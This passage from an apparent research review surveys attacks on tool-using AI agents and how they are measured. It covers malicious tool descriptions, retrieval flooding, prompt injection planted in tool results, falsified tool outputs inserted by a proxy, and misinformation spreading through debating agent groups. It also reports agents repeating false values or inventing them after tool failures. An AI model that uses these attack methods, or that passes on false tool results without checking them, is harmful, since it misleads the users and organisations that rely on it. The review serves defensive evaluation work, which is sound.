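Those results also assume that the attacker has full access to the retriever's internals. In the second stage, GPT-4o mini called the malicious tools on 39% to 56% of new queries when the attacker had that access, but on only 5% to 26% without it. Wang and colleagues calculated the paper's 100% rates for denial of service using only trials in which the agent had already called the malicious tool. With ToolBench's retriever, GPT-4o mini called the malicious tool on 38.6% of new YouTube queries.

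Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ToolTweak*, showed that an attacker can make an agent favour a tool by rewording its name and description, without planting any instructions. They took ten tasks with five suitable ToolBench APIs each and skipped retrieval, so the model always saw all five. A language model then revised one tool's name and description over ten rounds, using subjective wording and implied comparisons with competitors, and checked after each round how often the agent chose it. Five equivalent tools should each get about 20% of the calls. ToolTweak raised the target's share to 81.6% with DeepSeek's chat model, 48.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 34.0% with Llama 3.1 8B. Using the same paragraph of praise for every tool did better on average (about 65%, against 56% for ToolTweak). Promoting a tool this way is close to search engine optimisation, and an honest company might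 do it without thinking of it as an attack.

Jawad and Brunel (2026), in *ToolFlood*, attacked retrieval by crowding out legitimate tools. Their method generates thousands of candidate tools and keeps a small set whose descriptions closely match many likely requests, until the attacker can fill all five places in the list of retrieved tools. On a ToolBench library of 11,759 tools, this took an average of 145 added tools, or 1.2% of the library. The attacker's tools filled the whole list for 91% of new requests on the targeted tasks, and GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini chose one of them 94.6% to 96.1% of the time. The similar rates make sense because even a very careful model can't choose a legitimate tool that isn't on the list.

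A filter for injected instructions had no effect on ToolFlood. Limiting each publisher to two places in the top five worked best. In a separate test with 100 added tools, this limit cut the attack's success rate from 84.8% to 41.4%, but an attacker could evade it by opening more accounts.

### A user task and an attacker task

Cedar could also put its instructions in the product notes that a legitimate price service returns, without changing the tool library. Two benchmarks from 2024 set the pattern for testing this. In InjecAgent, by Zhan and colleagues, a user asks for something ordinary and the tool result contains an instruction to do something else. AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues, places similar pairs of tasks in a working environment where the agent makes a series of tool calls. It scores separately whether the agent finishes the user's task and whether it carries out the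 attacker's. The separate scores are important because an agent could resist every injection by refusing to do anything, including the user's task.

In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) extended this design to the Model Context Protocol. They combined 65 user tasks, 6 attacker tasks and 12 kinds of attack into 2,000 trials, and ran real tools instead of simulating them. They judged whether an attack had worked by checking the state of the computer afterwards, for example whether a file had changed. The average attack success rate across ten models was 40.35%, but rates varied widely.

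| Model | Instruction in tool description | Tool result impersonates the user | Tool result gives a false error | Average over 12 attacks | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.9% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 37.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 52.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 7.5% | 19.0% | 30.3% | 32.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 65.6% | 85.3% | 60.9% | 86.4% |
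| GPT-4o mini | 2.6% | 91.8% | 64.9% | 58.6% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9% | 35.1% | 19.0% | 19.7% | 34.1% |

GPT-5 almost never obeyed instructions in these two kinds of tool result but obeyed nearly half of those in tool descriptions, while GPT-4o mini did roughly the reverse. Which of the two models looks safer therefore depends on where a test plants its instructions. Llama 3.1 8B obeyed planted instructions least often on average, but it completed only a third of the user tasks, so it may look safer partly because it can't carry out complicated instructions.

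Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable because they are better at using tools and following instructions. GPT-5 doesn't fit this well, since it completed 84.3% of user tasks but had a below-average attack success rate. The average success rate also combines attacks of very different severity. In the most successful kind, at 76.5%, a tool requests information it doesn't need, such as the name of the agent's model. This is much less serious than an instruction to shut down a running program.

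The score for user tasks measures only whether the agent called the required tools, so an agent that repeated a false price would still get full credit, as it would under ToolBench's pass rate.

### Success rates for frontier models in 2026

The models in that benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, and developers report much lower attack success rates for newer ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's August figures for the three GPT-5.6 models. Attacks through tools and outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna, compared with about 0.05% on Sol for attacks typed directly into the chat. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reports that in October GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks, which matter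 most for agents, therefore succeeded 2.87% of the time, still far more often than direct ones.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5 are lower still. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample, this result would still be compatible with a true failure rate of around 2%. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. TechFeed describes that test as a joint project with Anthropic and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The test replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had come close to a perfect score.

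Comparisons across developers are harder to find. Wizwand's leaderboard for the LivePI benchmark, *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* (2026), lists May results of 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 16.6% for Kimi K2.5, 27.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 27.8% for GLM-5 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The security company PromptArmor reports in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks work on frontier models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them, just as developers have an interest in low numbers.

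The success rate of injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 varies considerably with the setting. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. In LivePI, the rate was 10.7%.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A test with a fixed list of attacks measures resistance only to those attacks, but a real attacker can see what fails and change it. Sneh and colleagues tested this on a small scale with ToolTweak. Their defence used a model to rewrite every tool description in neutral language before the agent read it. This cut the target tool's share of calls with DeepSeek from 81.6% to 48.6%. When the attacker repeated the ten rounds of revision against the defended agent, the share rose to 59.7%. Across all six models,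 the attacker regained a little over half of the share that the defence had removed.

Frontier models show a similar gap. Claude Opus 4.8 failed on 0.5% of single attempts using Gray Swan's list of attacks. VentureBeat reports that it failed on 7.03% of attempts by an adaptive attacker in a coding environment, or 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. The 0.5% figure alone would have been misleading, although adaptation may not explain the whole gap because the scenarios also differed.

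Developers can train models to resist prompt injection using attacks generated by automated tools, but the attacks need to be varied. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes an experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One attack tool succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while another succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each collection, then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks chosen because the original model had failed them. At worst, attackers hijacked the version trained on the larger collection in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the other version in 11. The version trained on the larger collection did worse in three of four such comparisons. The researchers believe that the attack tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the model learned to resist those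 and little else.

*PIPETTE* (2026) rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. On AgentDojo, ready-made attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks that were unusually hard to defend. Because of that difficulty, the difference between the two rates overstates the effect of rewriting alone.

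### Why a low rate matters to an agent that reads thousands of documents

If planted instructions succeed independently, each with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose a purchasing company's agent reads 10,000 documents a month, 100 of which contain planted instructions. The agent would have an 18% chance of obeying at least one at Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2%, and about a 95% chance at GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%.

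Real attempts are not fully independent, and comparing the formula with published results shows how far off it is. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts | Measured | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
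| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |

The formula is roughly right for a few attempts but much too pessimistic for many, probably because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and never in others. The 18% and 95% above are therefore probably too high for any one agent. But the expected number of successes is the same whether or not the attempts are independent. If a thousand companies ran such an agent and the 0.2% rate held, planted instructions would succeed about 200 times a month in total.

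The success rate might be lower in practice, because most attackers are less skilled than professional testers. But *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Thousands of agents could read one such page, and a single payment may be enough to make it worthwhile for the attacker. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1% success rate against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk.

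### From the first agent to the second

All of these tests measure only the agent that reads the planted text. In the laptop purchase, they would estimate how often the researcher agent obeys Cedar's product notes. The chance that the notes also mislead the analyst is that rate multiplied by the rate at which the analyst accepts what a compromised researcher sends, and none of the tests measures that acceptance rate.

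It could be low if the analyst compares Cedar's offer with the others and rejects the recommendation, or high if the analyst sees only the recommendation and not the instruction behind it. Even a researcher that ignores the instruction may copy the product notes into its report, and the analyst could then obey the instruction in those notes.

Many of the successful attacks, such as shutting down a program, also produce no false claim that an agent could pass on. ToolCommander comes closest to testing a false belief, because it uses tool results to tell the agent that other tools are broken. But Wang and colleagues measured only what the same agent did next, and they list misinformation among the attacks they did not explore.

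## Tests in which tools return false facts

Researchers study how false information from tools affects agents by falsifying tool results and checking whether the agent's answer changes. Because they know the true answer, they can measure whether the agent is right, which ToolBench's pass rate does not measure. In the main tests, all from 2026, agents often repeated false values, sometimes when one more tool call would have returned the correct data.

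### Altering a result on its way to the agent

Most of these tests put a small program, called a proxy, between the agent and its tool. When the agent makes a call, the proxy either sends the call to the tool or looks up a stored copy of an earlier response. It then changes the answer and returns it to the agent in the original format. Cedar's false price of $745 could reach the researcher agent this way, without an error message or a planted instruction.

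Researchers can then run the same task with the proxy on and with it off. The model, question and tools stay the same, so any drop in accuracy beyond ordinary variation between runs comes from the false result. The run with the proxy off is necessary because agents also make mistakes when their tools work.

Agents handle tool failures much better when the response states that the tool failed. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed still gave a value, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. When the response stated the failure, they reported it honestly.

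### POTEMKIN and poisoned search results

In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built POTEMKIN, a proxy that works with the Model Context Protocol. They used it in more than 11,000 runs on five agents, all built on models from 2024.

In the first experiment, an agent had to judge whether a claim was true, using a search tool that returned ten passages. The claims came from a set of 150 that fact-checkers had labelled. The proxy replaced one, three or five of the passages with false ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 models wrote the false passages, so no agent read text from its own model family.

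Zhan and colleagues measured the drift rate, which is the share of an agent's verdicts that were wrong, excluding abstentions. If an agent judges 100 claims, abstains on 20 and gets 40 wrong, its drift rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%. An agent that abstained on 90 and got 5 of the other 10 wrong would have the same drift rate but would mislead its user far less often.

| Model | No false passages | 1 of 10 false | 3 of 10 false | 5 of 10 false |
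|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 37.3% | 54.7% | 58.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0% | 29.3% | 43.3% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.4% | 33.3% | 58.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.8% | 71.1% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.7% | 34.7% | 50.7% | 66.2% |
| All runs | 7.9% | 40.2% | 55.8% | 57.9% |

A single false passage raised the overall error rate by 32 percentage points, possibly because it addressed the claim directly and many of the nine honest passages didn't. The overall rate then levelled off between three and five false passages, but DeepSeek-V3's kept rising. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's apparent improvement could easily be due to chance, since each figure is based on about 150 runs.

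The drift rate also depended on the style of the false passages. It was 54.8% for passages in the neutral tone of a news agency, 42.4% for a formal style full of citations, and 36.9% for informal, hedged rumour. All five models were most vulnerable to the news style. Zhan and colleagues suggest that training has taught models to distrust text that is obviously trying to persuade. Filters that look for suspicious language are likely to miss the most effective passages, which contained the least of it.

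Zhan and colleagues also report that agents reject true claims more often when the claims are hedged, which they call the "Punishment of Honesty", but the evidence for this is weaker. They wrote pairs of claims that differed only in confidence, such as "results suggest" and "results prove". Agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of the hedged true claims and 6.8% of the confident ones. On false claims the wording made little difference (43.1% errors for hedged claims, 45.7% for confident ones). But the percentages for individual models imply only about 15 true claims of each kind per model, so the overall rates for true claims amount to roughly 10 errors against 5. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 account for the whole difference. If the effect is real, an attacker could get an agent to reject a true statement by making it sound less certain, but this needs a larger test.

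### Fake papers that cite one another

POTEMKIN's other experiment tested whether agents would waste tool calls on fake papers. Each agent had ten calls to review the literature on a topic by searching a stored collection of 9,878 real papers and following their references. Zhan and colleagues added fake papers that cited one another in loops of two, three or five steps.

The main score was the share of runs in which the agent opened a fake paper. Zhan and colleagues also calculated this share for only the "engaged" runs, in which the agent opened at least one paper and followed at least one set of references.

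| Model | Entered the trap, all runs | Engaged runs | Entered the trap, engaged runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.6% | 201 of 448 | 99.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.3% | 110 of 447 | 50.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.6% | 8 of 450 | 87.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96.1% | 245 of 441 | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.7% | 297 of 443 | 95.6% |

Llama 3 hardly used the tools, which makes it look by far the safest when all runs are counted. It entered the trap in seven of the eight runs where it did use them. An agent that never opens a paper avoids fake ones but can't review the literature, so Zhan and colleagues treat it as untested instead of robust. The rates for engaged runs alone probably overstate how often agents are trapped, because following a fake paper's references counts as engagement, which makes trapped runs more likely to be included.

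Excluding Llama 3, agents that entered the trap used between 45% and 73% of their paper lookups on fakes. Only 0.9% of runs revisited fake papers two or more times, although the paper describes infinite loops. More often, the agent ran out of calls after one revisit or trusted the fakes. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 both presented a nonexistent survey as a key source in their literature reviews, so these traps can produce false beliefs as well as waste calls.

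Zhan and colleagues conclude that resistance to false passages and resistance to traps are separate abilities, and that having one often makes an agent worse at the other. The first claim has some support, since a classifier trained to predict whether one kind of attack would succeed did barely better than chance on the other. The second claim doesn't fit their results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on both tests, leaving out Llama 3, which wasn't tested on navigation, and Qwen2.5 was the worst or nearly the worst on both.

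A smaller test covered GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with up to 100 scenarios per model. With half the passages false, the average drift rate was 42.5%, down from 58.4% for the 2024 models. Rates ranged from 26.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 52.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The newer models entered the trap 72.7% of the time, the same rate as the older models excluding Llama 3, but some got out much faster. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each wasted less than 20% of their steps. Developers have since replaced these models too.

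### Why distrusting tools is not a solution

Developers give agents tools because language models get facts wrong and lack current information, such as today's prices. An agent that defers to its tools avoids many of those errors but takes on any errors in their results. Zhan and colleagues call this the "Grounding Paradox".

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) had agents answer the same questions with correct tool results, with misleading ones and with none. The models they tested are from 2024 and are now dated.

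| Task | Model | Correct results | No results | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | Qwen2.5 7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Fact-checking (FEVER) | Qwen2.5 7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Arithmetic with a calculator (GSM8K) | Qwen2.5 7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

The HotpotQA scores measure how much the answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers. In every row, scores were lower with misleading results than with no results.

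GPT-4o's score rose 13 points with a working search tool and fell 50 with a misleading one. If the results for each question were either entirely correct or entirely misleading, GPT-4o would score higher without the tool once more than about 21% of questions had misleading results. For Qwen2.5 7B, the threshold would be about 56%. GPT-4o is the stronger model and answers more questions correctly without the tool, so good results help it less than they help Qwen2.5 7B and misleading results hurt it more.

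Some of the drop in scores may not be due to false beliefs, because the misleading passages in the HotpotQA rows were mostly off-topic, and an agent that found nothing useful and gave no answer would also score badly. But when the wrong passages were on a related topic, Qwen2.5 scored 9.5, well below the 22.3 it scored with no results. It scored 39.1 when the first result was misleading and later ones could be correct.

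An agent can also go wrong by trusting its tools too little. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 750 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate that required a tool. The simulated tool returned a value that contradicted what the model probably remembered, such as an unexpected share price, and the model passed if it used that value. Grok 4.3 did best, with 86.3%. In most failures, the model never called the tool. Seventeen models called the tool but ignored its result in at most 5.5% of tasks, while the older Llama 3.1 70B did so in 11.2% and Llama 3.1 8B in 30.4%. In the laptop purchase, an agent that ignored the result would receive Cedar's correct price of $845 but report last year's price from memory.

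ToolFailBench therefore rewards accepting a surprising value from a tool, which the other tests penalise. Making an agent more or less trusting of all tool results would improve its score on one kind of test and worsen it on the other. Zhan and colleagues found this tradeoff when they told agents to scrutinise tool results. The success rate of attacks with false passages fell from 41% to 14%, but the share of tasks that agents completed with accurate tools also fell, from 83% to 54%. To do well on both kinds of test, an agent needs some evidence about which results are wrong.

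### ToxicBench, where the correct data is still there

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) introduces ToxicBench, a benchmark in which an agent answers a question about a small table of data, such as which store had the highest revenue. The tool correctly finds that it was Store B, with $450,000, but a proxy changes the answer to Store A. The table stays the same, so the agent can find the error by checking the rows.

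Tao and Yin wrote the tables themselves. Each has 3 to 12 rows and covers a subject such as sales, stock or clinics. Some falsifications scale a total up or down. Others swap two labels, swap the treatment and control groups, or supply an outdated description of a column. The main test's 118 tasks come from only 87 templates, and many are variants of one another.

They also checked the benchmark more carefully than usual. After an audit of the original 60 numerical tasks, they corrected seven wrong reference answers and two missing ties, and dropped two ambiguous questions. Two separate programs then recomputed the answers to all 118 tasks and 13 others that involve combining tables. A scripted test confirmed that the falsification changed the conclusion in 119 of these 131 tasks, and in all 119 the raw data was enough to correct it. In 192 of 200 runs, two human raters agreed with the automatic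 scorer about whether the agent had succeeded.

The largest set of results is for GPT-5.4 mini, a small model from 2026, in three common agent frameworks. The last two columns cover only the runs in which a falsified result reached the agent.

| Framework | Correct, clean run | Correct, falsified run | Runs with a falsified result | Repeated the false answer without checking or questioning it | Checked or questioned it and answered correctly |
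|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 101 of 118 | 38% | 33% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 87 of 118 | 53% | 15% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 101 of 118 | 27% | 32% |

Most of the remaining runs ended in a correct answer with no recorded check. This can happen when the proxy changes one mention of a figure and misses another. In a small follow-up on a public penguin dataset, Tao and Yin examined four altered results and found that all of them still contained the right answer.

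On a smaller set of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost less accuracy than GPT-5.4 mini or Qwen3.6 35B. Averaged over the three frameworks, accuracy on numerical questions fell from 99% to 78% for Claude, from 99% to 49% for GPT-5.4 mini, and from 86% to 53% for Qwen.

Across all three models, agents checked a falsified result about a fifth of the time when the proxy had scaled a total or swapped a label, and two thirds of the time when it had supplied outdated metadata. Their recovery rates were nearly the same as their checking rates (21% and 21% for swapped labels, 65% and 67% for metadata), so agents that went back to the data usually got the right answer. They seldom checked swapped labels, perhaps because $450,000 is a reasonable revenue for either store.

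### A second attempt, with and without clean data

Tao and Yin's proposed remedy, Generic Guard, runs each task twice. The second attempt receives the first answer as an untrusted claim and has to check it against the data. Both attempts also get a checklist covering things such as units, denominators and labels. Tao and Yin compared Generic Guard with simpler methods, using Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Method | Correct with falsified results | Average time |
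|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% | 17 seconds |
| Two separate attempts, keeping the second answer | 100% | 36 seconds |
| Second attempt checks the first, no checklist | 90% | 34 seconds |
| Generic Guard | 97% | 40 seconds |

Generic Guard did better than a single attempt but not better than a plain second attempt, which was also slightly faster. The 90% figure for checking without a list may be too low, because on 20 tasks from the human evaluation, raters accepted all of that method's answers while the automatic scorer accepted 16.

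A plain second attempt scored perfectly largely because the proxy falsified only the first suitable result, so the second attempt could usually get clean data. A price service with a wrong entry for Cedar would instead return the same $745 on every attempt.

Tao and Yin therefore ran a version in which the proxy could also falsify later results. In 1,572 runs of the three two-attempt methods, they found 101 cases where an agent checked and still gave the false answer. In 78 of those, every relevant check returned false data. In the other 23, the agent received at least one unaltered result, though it may not have settled the question. A more controlled experiment used 24 questions about three public datasets. Agents that had started from a false result corrected it in 95 of 96 second attempts when the new data was unaltered, and in none of 96 when the proxy had falsified all of it.

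These results suggest that where an agent checks matters more than whether it is told to check. In the laptop example, the researcher agent would need to check Cedar's own website or a second price service. ToxicBench doesn't test this because every check goes back to the same table.

### Tools that behave well until the last step

Trying out an unfamiliar tool first may not help either. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRUST-Bench, a set of 1,970 episodes in which an agent makes three trial calls to a tool and then proposes a final action. In the harmful episodes, the tool does damage only if the final call contains a particular combination of settings. One search tool, for example, works normally until the agent asks it to export its results with cross-checking turned off. Each harmful episode has a safe counterpart with the same tool and a similar task. A price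 service could mislead an agent in the same way, by quoting accurate prices for one or two laptops and a false price for forty.

TRUST-Bench tests guards, programs that read the record of an episode and decide whether to allow the final action. It doesn't measure how often agents believe a tool's false output. GPT-5.4, acting as a guard without special training, allowed 22.2% of harmful actions but blocked 80.4% of safe ones, which made it too cautious to be useful. Two existing safeguards, ToolShield and GuardAgent, allowed every action. Yan and colleagues trained their own guard on episodes of this kind, and the best version allowed 4.2% of harmful actions and blocked 5.0% of safe ones. On unfamiliar types of tool, it allowed 2.4% of harmful actions but blocked 25.5% of safe ones.

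In a separate test, GPT-5.4 accepted every final action after one or two trial calls and began to tell good actions from bad ones only after three. But the trial calls can contain clues. In one worked example, two of the three calls reported mismatched checksums, a sign that data had changed. So a tool that behaved perfectly during its trial would be harder to catch.

### Newer models, and tools that are themselves agents

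*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the widest recent comparison. It tested 14 models with falsified results from three tools: a web search, a program that runs code, and a sub-agent, which is a second language model that does part of the work and reports back. When the falsehoods were plausible, the models repeated them in 68.0% of cases for search, 40.1% for the sub-agent and 35.5% for code.

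Some of this is reasonable, since a model that can't answer a question itself has to rely on something. But the models also repeated the false content on questions they had answered correctly without a tool, in 56.4%, 26.8% and 33.5% of cases respectively. For example, all 14 models initially named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading false search results.

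Most of those 14 were small or mid-sized models. Yang and colleagues also ran part of the search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Each repeated the false answer about half the time, and in 33–40% of cases where it had known the right answer. This is better than the average of the 14 but still a high rate for models released in 2026.

The agents sometimes gave a false result even when their written reasoning mentioned a conflict. This was the case for 88% of one Qwen model's false answers in code tasks and 96% of another's. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a falsehood included a warning to the user. Instructing the agents to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced the rate at which they repeated false results from 40.2% to 30.4% for code, but only from 75.4% to 70.0% for search.

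*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) reports a small study of a more recent model, Claude Opus 5, in which results varied widely with the set-up. Bronder asked the model for the colour code of an invented item and let it abstain. When a tool result gave a false code, the model repeated it in 14 of 24 trials, but in only 7 of 24 when Bronder reran the test four days later. With a different layout, in which the user announced the record beforehand, the model repeated the false code in 57 of 60 trials, and in 60 of 60 when the same claim arrived as ordinary text. The model had no other evidence about the code in any of these trials, so accepting it was not especially gullible. In an earlier run with a reliable checking tool, the model used the tool in all 144 trials and never gave a false code.

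Yang and colleagues' sub-agent test comes closest to showing what happens when a misled agent reports to another agent. In a harder version, the main agent answered questions about long documents with the help of a sub-agent's report. It repeated the report's false claim 94.7% of the time, and 91.9% of the time on questions it had answered correctly without the report. The main agent heard from only one other agent, unlike in a group debate, where other members can contradict the false claim.

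## Experiments that misinform some members of a debating group

Suppose the company asks three analyst agents, instead of one, which supplier is cheapest, and only one of them has read the false claim that Cedar charges $745. The other two might correct that agent, or it might mislead them. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested groups like this, where no agent tries to deceive the others, in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*. All the agents run on the same model and follow the same rules, but only some have read a false passage.

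### The false passages and the rules of debate

Becker and colleagues built a collection called MINT from 1,142 existing questions. Of these, 381 are factual questions that take several steps to answer (Complex Web Questions), 379 ask whether most people would find an action ethical (ETHICS), and 382 ask which of two options fills a gap in a sentence (WinoGrande). For each question, Llama 3.3 70B wrote a plain false statement meant to lead the reader to a wrong answer, then rewrote it in eight styles, including rumour, clickbait and propaganda. This made nine passages per question, or 10,278 in total.

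Many of the passages are weak. One question is which country bordering Vietnam has the calling code 855 (Cambodia). The "false fact" is that the country with code 856 has a long-standing cultural exchange programme with Vietnam, and that this confuses travellers about the codes. It doesn't name a wrong country, so it gives a model little reason to change a correct answer.

For the debates, the researchers used only plain false facts that both GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.7-Flash judged misleading. This left 98 factual questions, 114 ethical ones and 183 from WinoGrande. On the ethical and WinoGrande questions, the selected false facts reduced a single agent's accuracy three to seven times as much as the rejected ones did, so the debate results apply to unusually effective misinformation.

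The researchers first tested Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B as single agents on all the questions. A relevant false passage lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of question. Irrelevant passages and meaningless filler usually changed accuracy by at most 6 points, so the harm came from the false content, not the extra text. Style had a smaller effect. Compared with stating the false fact plainly, presenting it as a fake news report raised the odds of an error by 28%, while presenting it as a rumour lowered them by 29%. News-style text also misled POTEMKIN's agents more than rumour did.

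In each debate, three copies of one model discuss a question for at least three turns, always speaking in the same order. Each agent sees the question, the current draft answer and the recent messages, and either agrees or proposes an improvement. Between zero and three of the agents also have the false passage in their role description. The others can't read the passage, only what those agents say. The instructions include no warning that the passage might be false.

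Becker and colleagues compared two ways of deciding the group's answer. Under voting, each agent states a final answer after the third turn and then votes anonymously. If the vote is tied, the debate continues for up to five turns. Under the rule they call consensus, the group's answer is the last speaker's answer in the final turn, even if the other two agents disagree.

### Three copies that never talk

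GPT-OSS-120B's results on the ethical questions show why debate can seem more protective than it is. A single agent answered 86.8% correctly without a false passage and 17.5% with one. In groups of three where one agent had read the passage, the agents debated and then voted, and 73.1% of the group's answers were correct. The debate may not explain why the groups did so much better than the single misinformed agent, because the two agents that hadn't read the passage could have outvoted the third without any discussion.

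To separate these effects, Becker and colleagues also ran the model three times independently on each question and took the majority answer. In this exposure-matched baseline, as many runs received the passage as there were misinformed members in the debate. With one misinformed run, the baseline scored 84.8%, nearly 12 points higher than the debate.

| Misinformed members | Debate, voting | Debate, last speaker decides | Independent runs, majority answer |
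|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 88.6% | 89.5% | 86.8% |
| 1 of 3 | 73.1% | 65.2% | 84.8% |
| 2 of 3 | 52.6% | 51.8% | 38.6% |
| 3 of 3 | 43.0% | 43.0% | 30.1% |

This was the worst result for debate under voting with one misinformed agent, but results for the other models and questions were broadly similar. The next table shows the accuracy of debate under voting minus that of the independent runs, in percentage points.

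| Model | Questions | 1 misinformed | 2 misinformed | 3 misinformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Factual | −4 | −1 | +6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ethical | −7 | +21 | +11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | WinoGrande | −8 | −7 | −7 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Factual | +1 | +19 | +18 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Ethical | −7 | +21 | +24 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | WinoGrande | −2 | +14 | +5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Factual | 0 | +13 | +11 |
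| GPT-OSS-120B | Ethical | −12 | +14 | +13 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | WinoGrande | −6 | +12 | +10 |

With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the independent runs. The evidence that it was worse is less consistent. After a correction for the study's 72 comparisons, only two of the seven losses under voting remain statistically significant, compared with five of the eight losses when the last speaker decides.

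Debate usually helped when most agents were misinformed, raising scores by up to 24 points under voting and 29 when the last speaker decided, but the baseline was very low. Under voting, groups in which all three agents had read the passage still scored 16 to 45 points below a single uninformed run.

One agent that has not read the falsehood could plausibly help two that have, but it is less clear why debate helps when all three have read it. Having to defend an answer may expose a conflict between the passage and an agent's prior knowledge. But the debating agents also had the passage in their role description, while the independent runs had it at the end of the user's message, where it may have had more influence. If so, some of the gain came from where the passage was placed, not from debate. Debate would also have had this advantage in the tests with one misinformed agent, where it still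 did no better.

The comparison also depends on how the baseline is scored. The factual questions had free-text answers, and on 23% to 58% of them no two of the three independent runs gave identical text. In those cases Becker and colleagues used the first run's answer. If they had counted those cases as errors, debate with one misinformed GLM-4.7-Flash agent would have appeared 16 points better than the independent runs, instead of about 1 point better. Debate also used many more tokens, roughly 10,000 to 50,000 per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for the three runs.

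### Why one misinformed agent has so much influence

A misinformed agent could sway the group because its argument is unusually convincing or because it has more chances to change another agent's mind. Becker and colleagues measured this with the adoption rate, the share of cases in which an agent that disagrees with another adopts the other's answer in the next turn.

Between the first and second turns, uninformed agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 10% to 32% of cases. When they disagreed with another uninformed agent, they adopted its answer in 26% to 71% of cases. So the misinformed agent was not especially persuasive, although the comparison is a little unfair because the other uninformed agent usually had the right answer.

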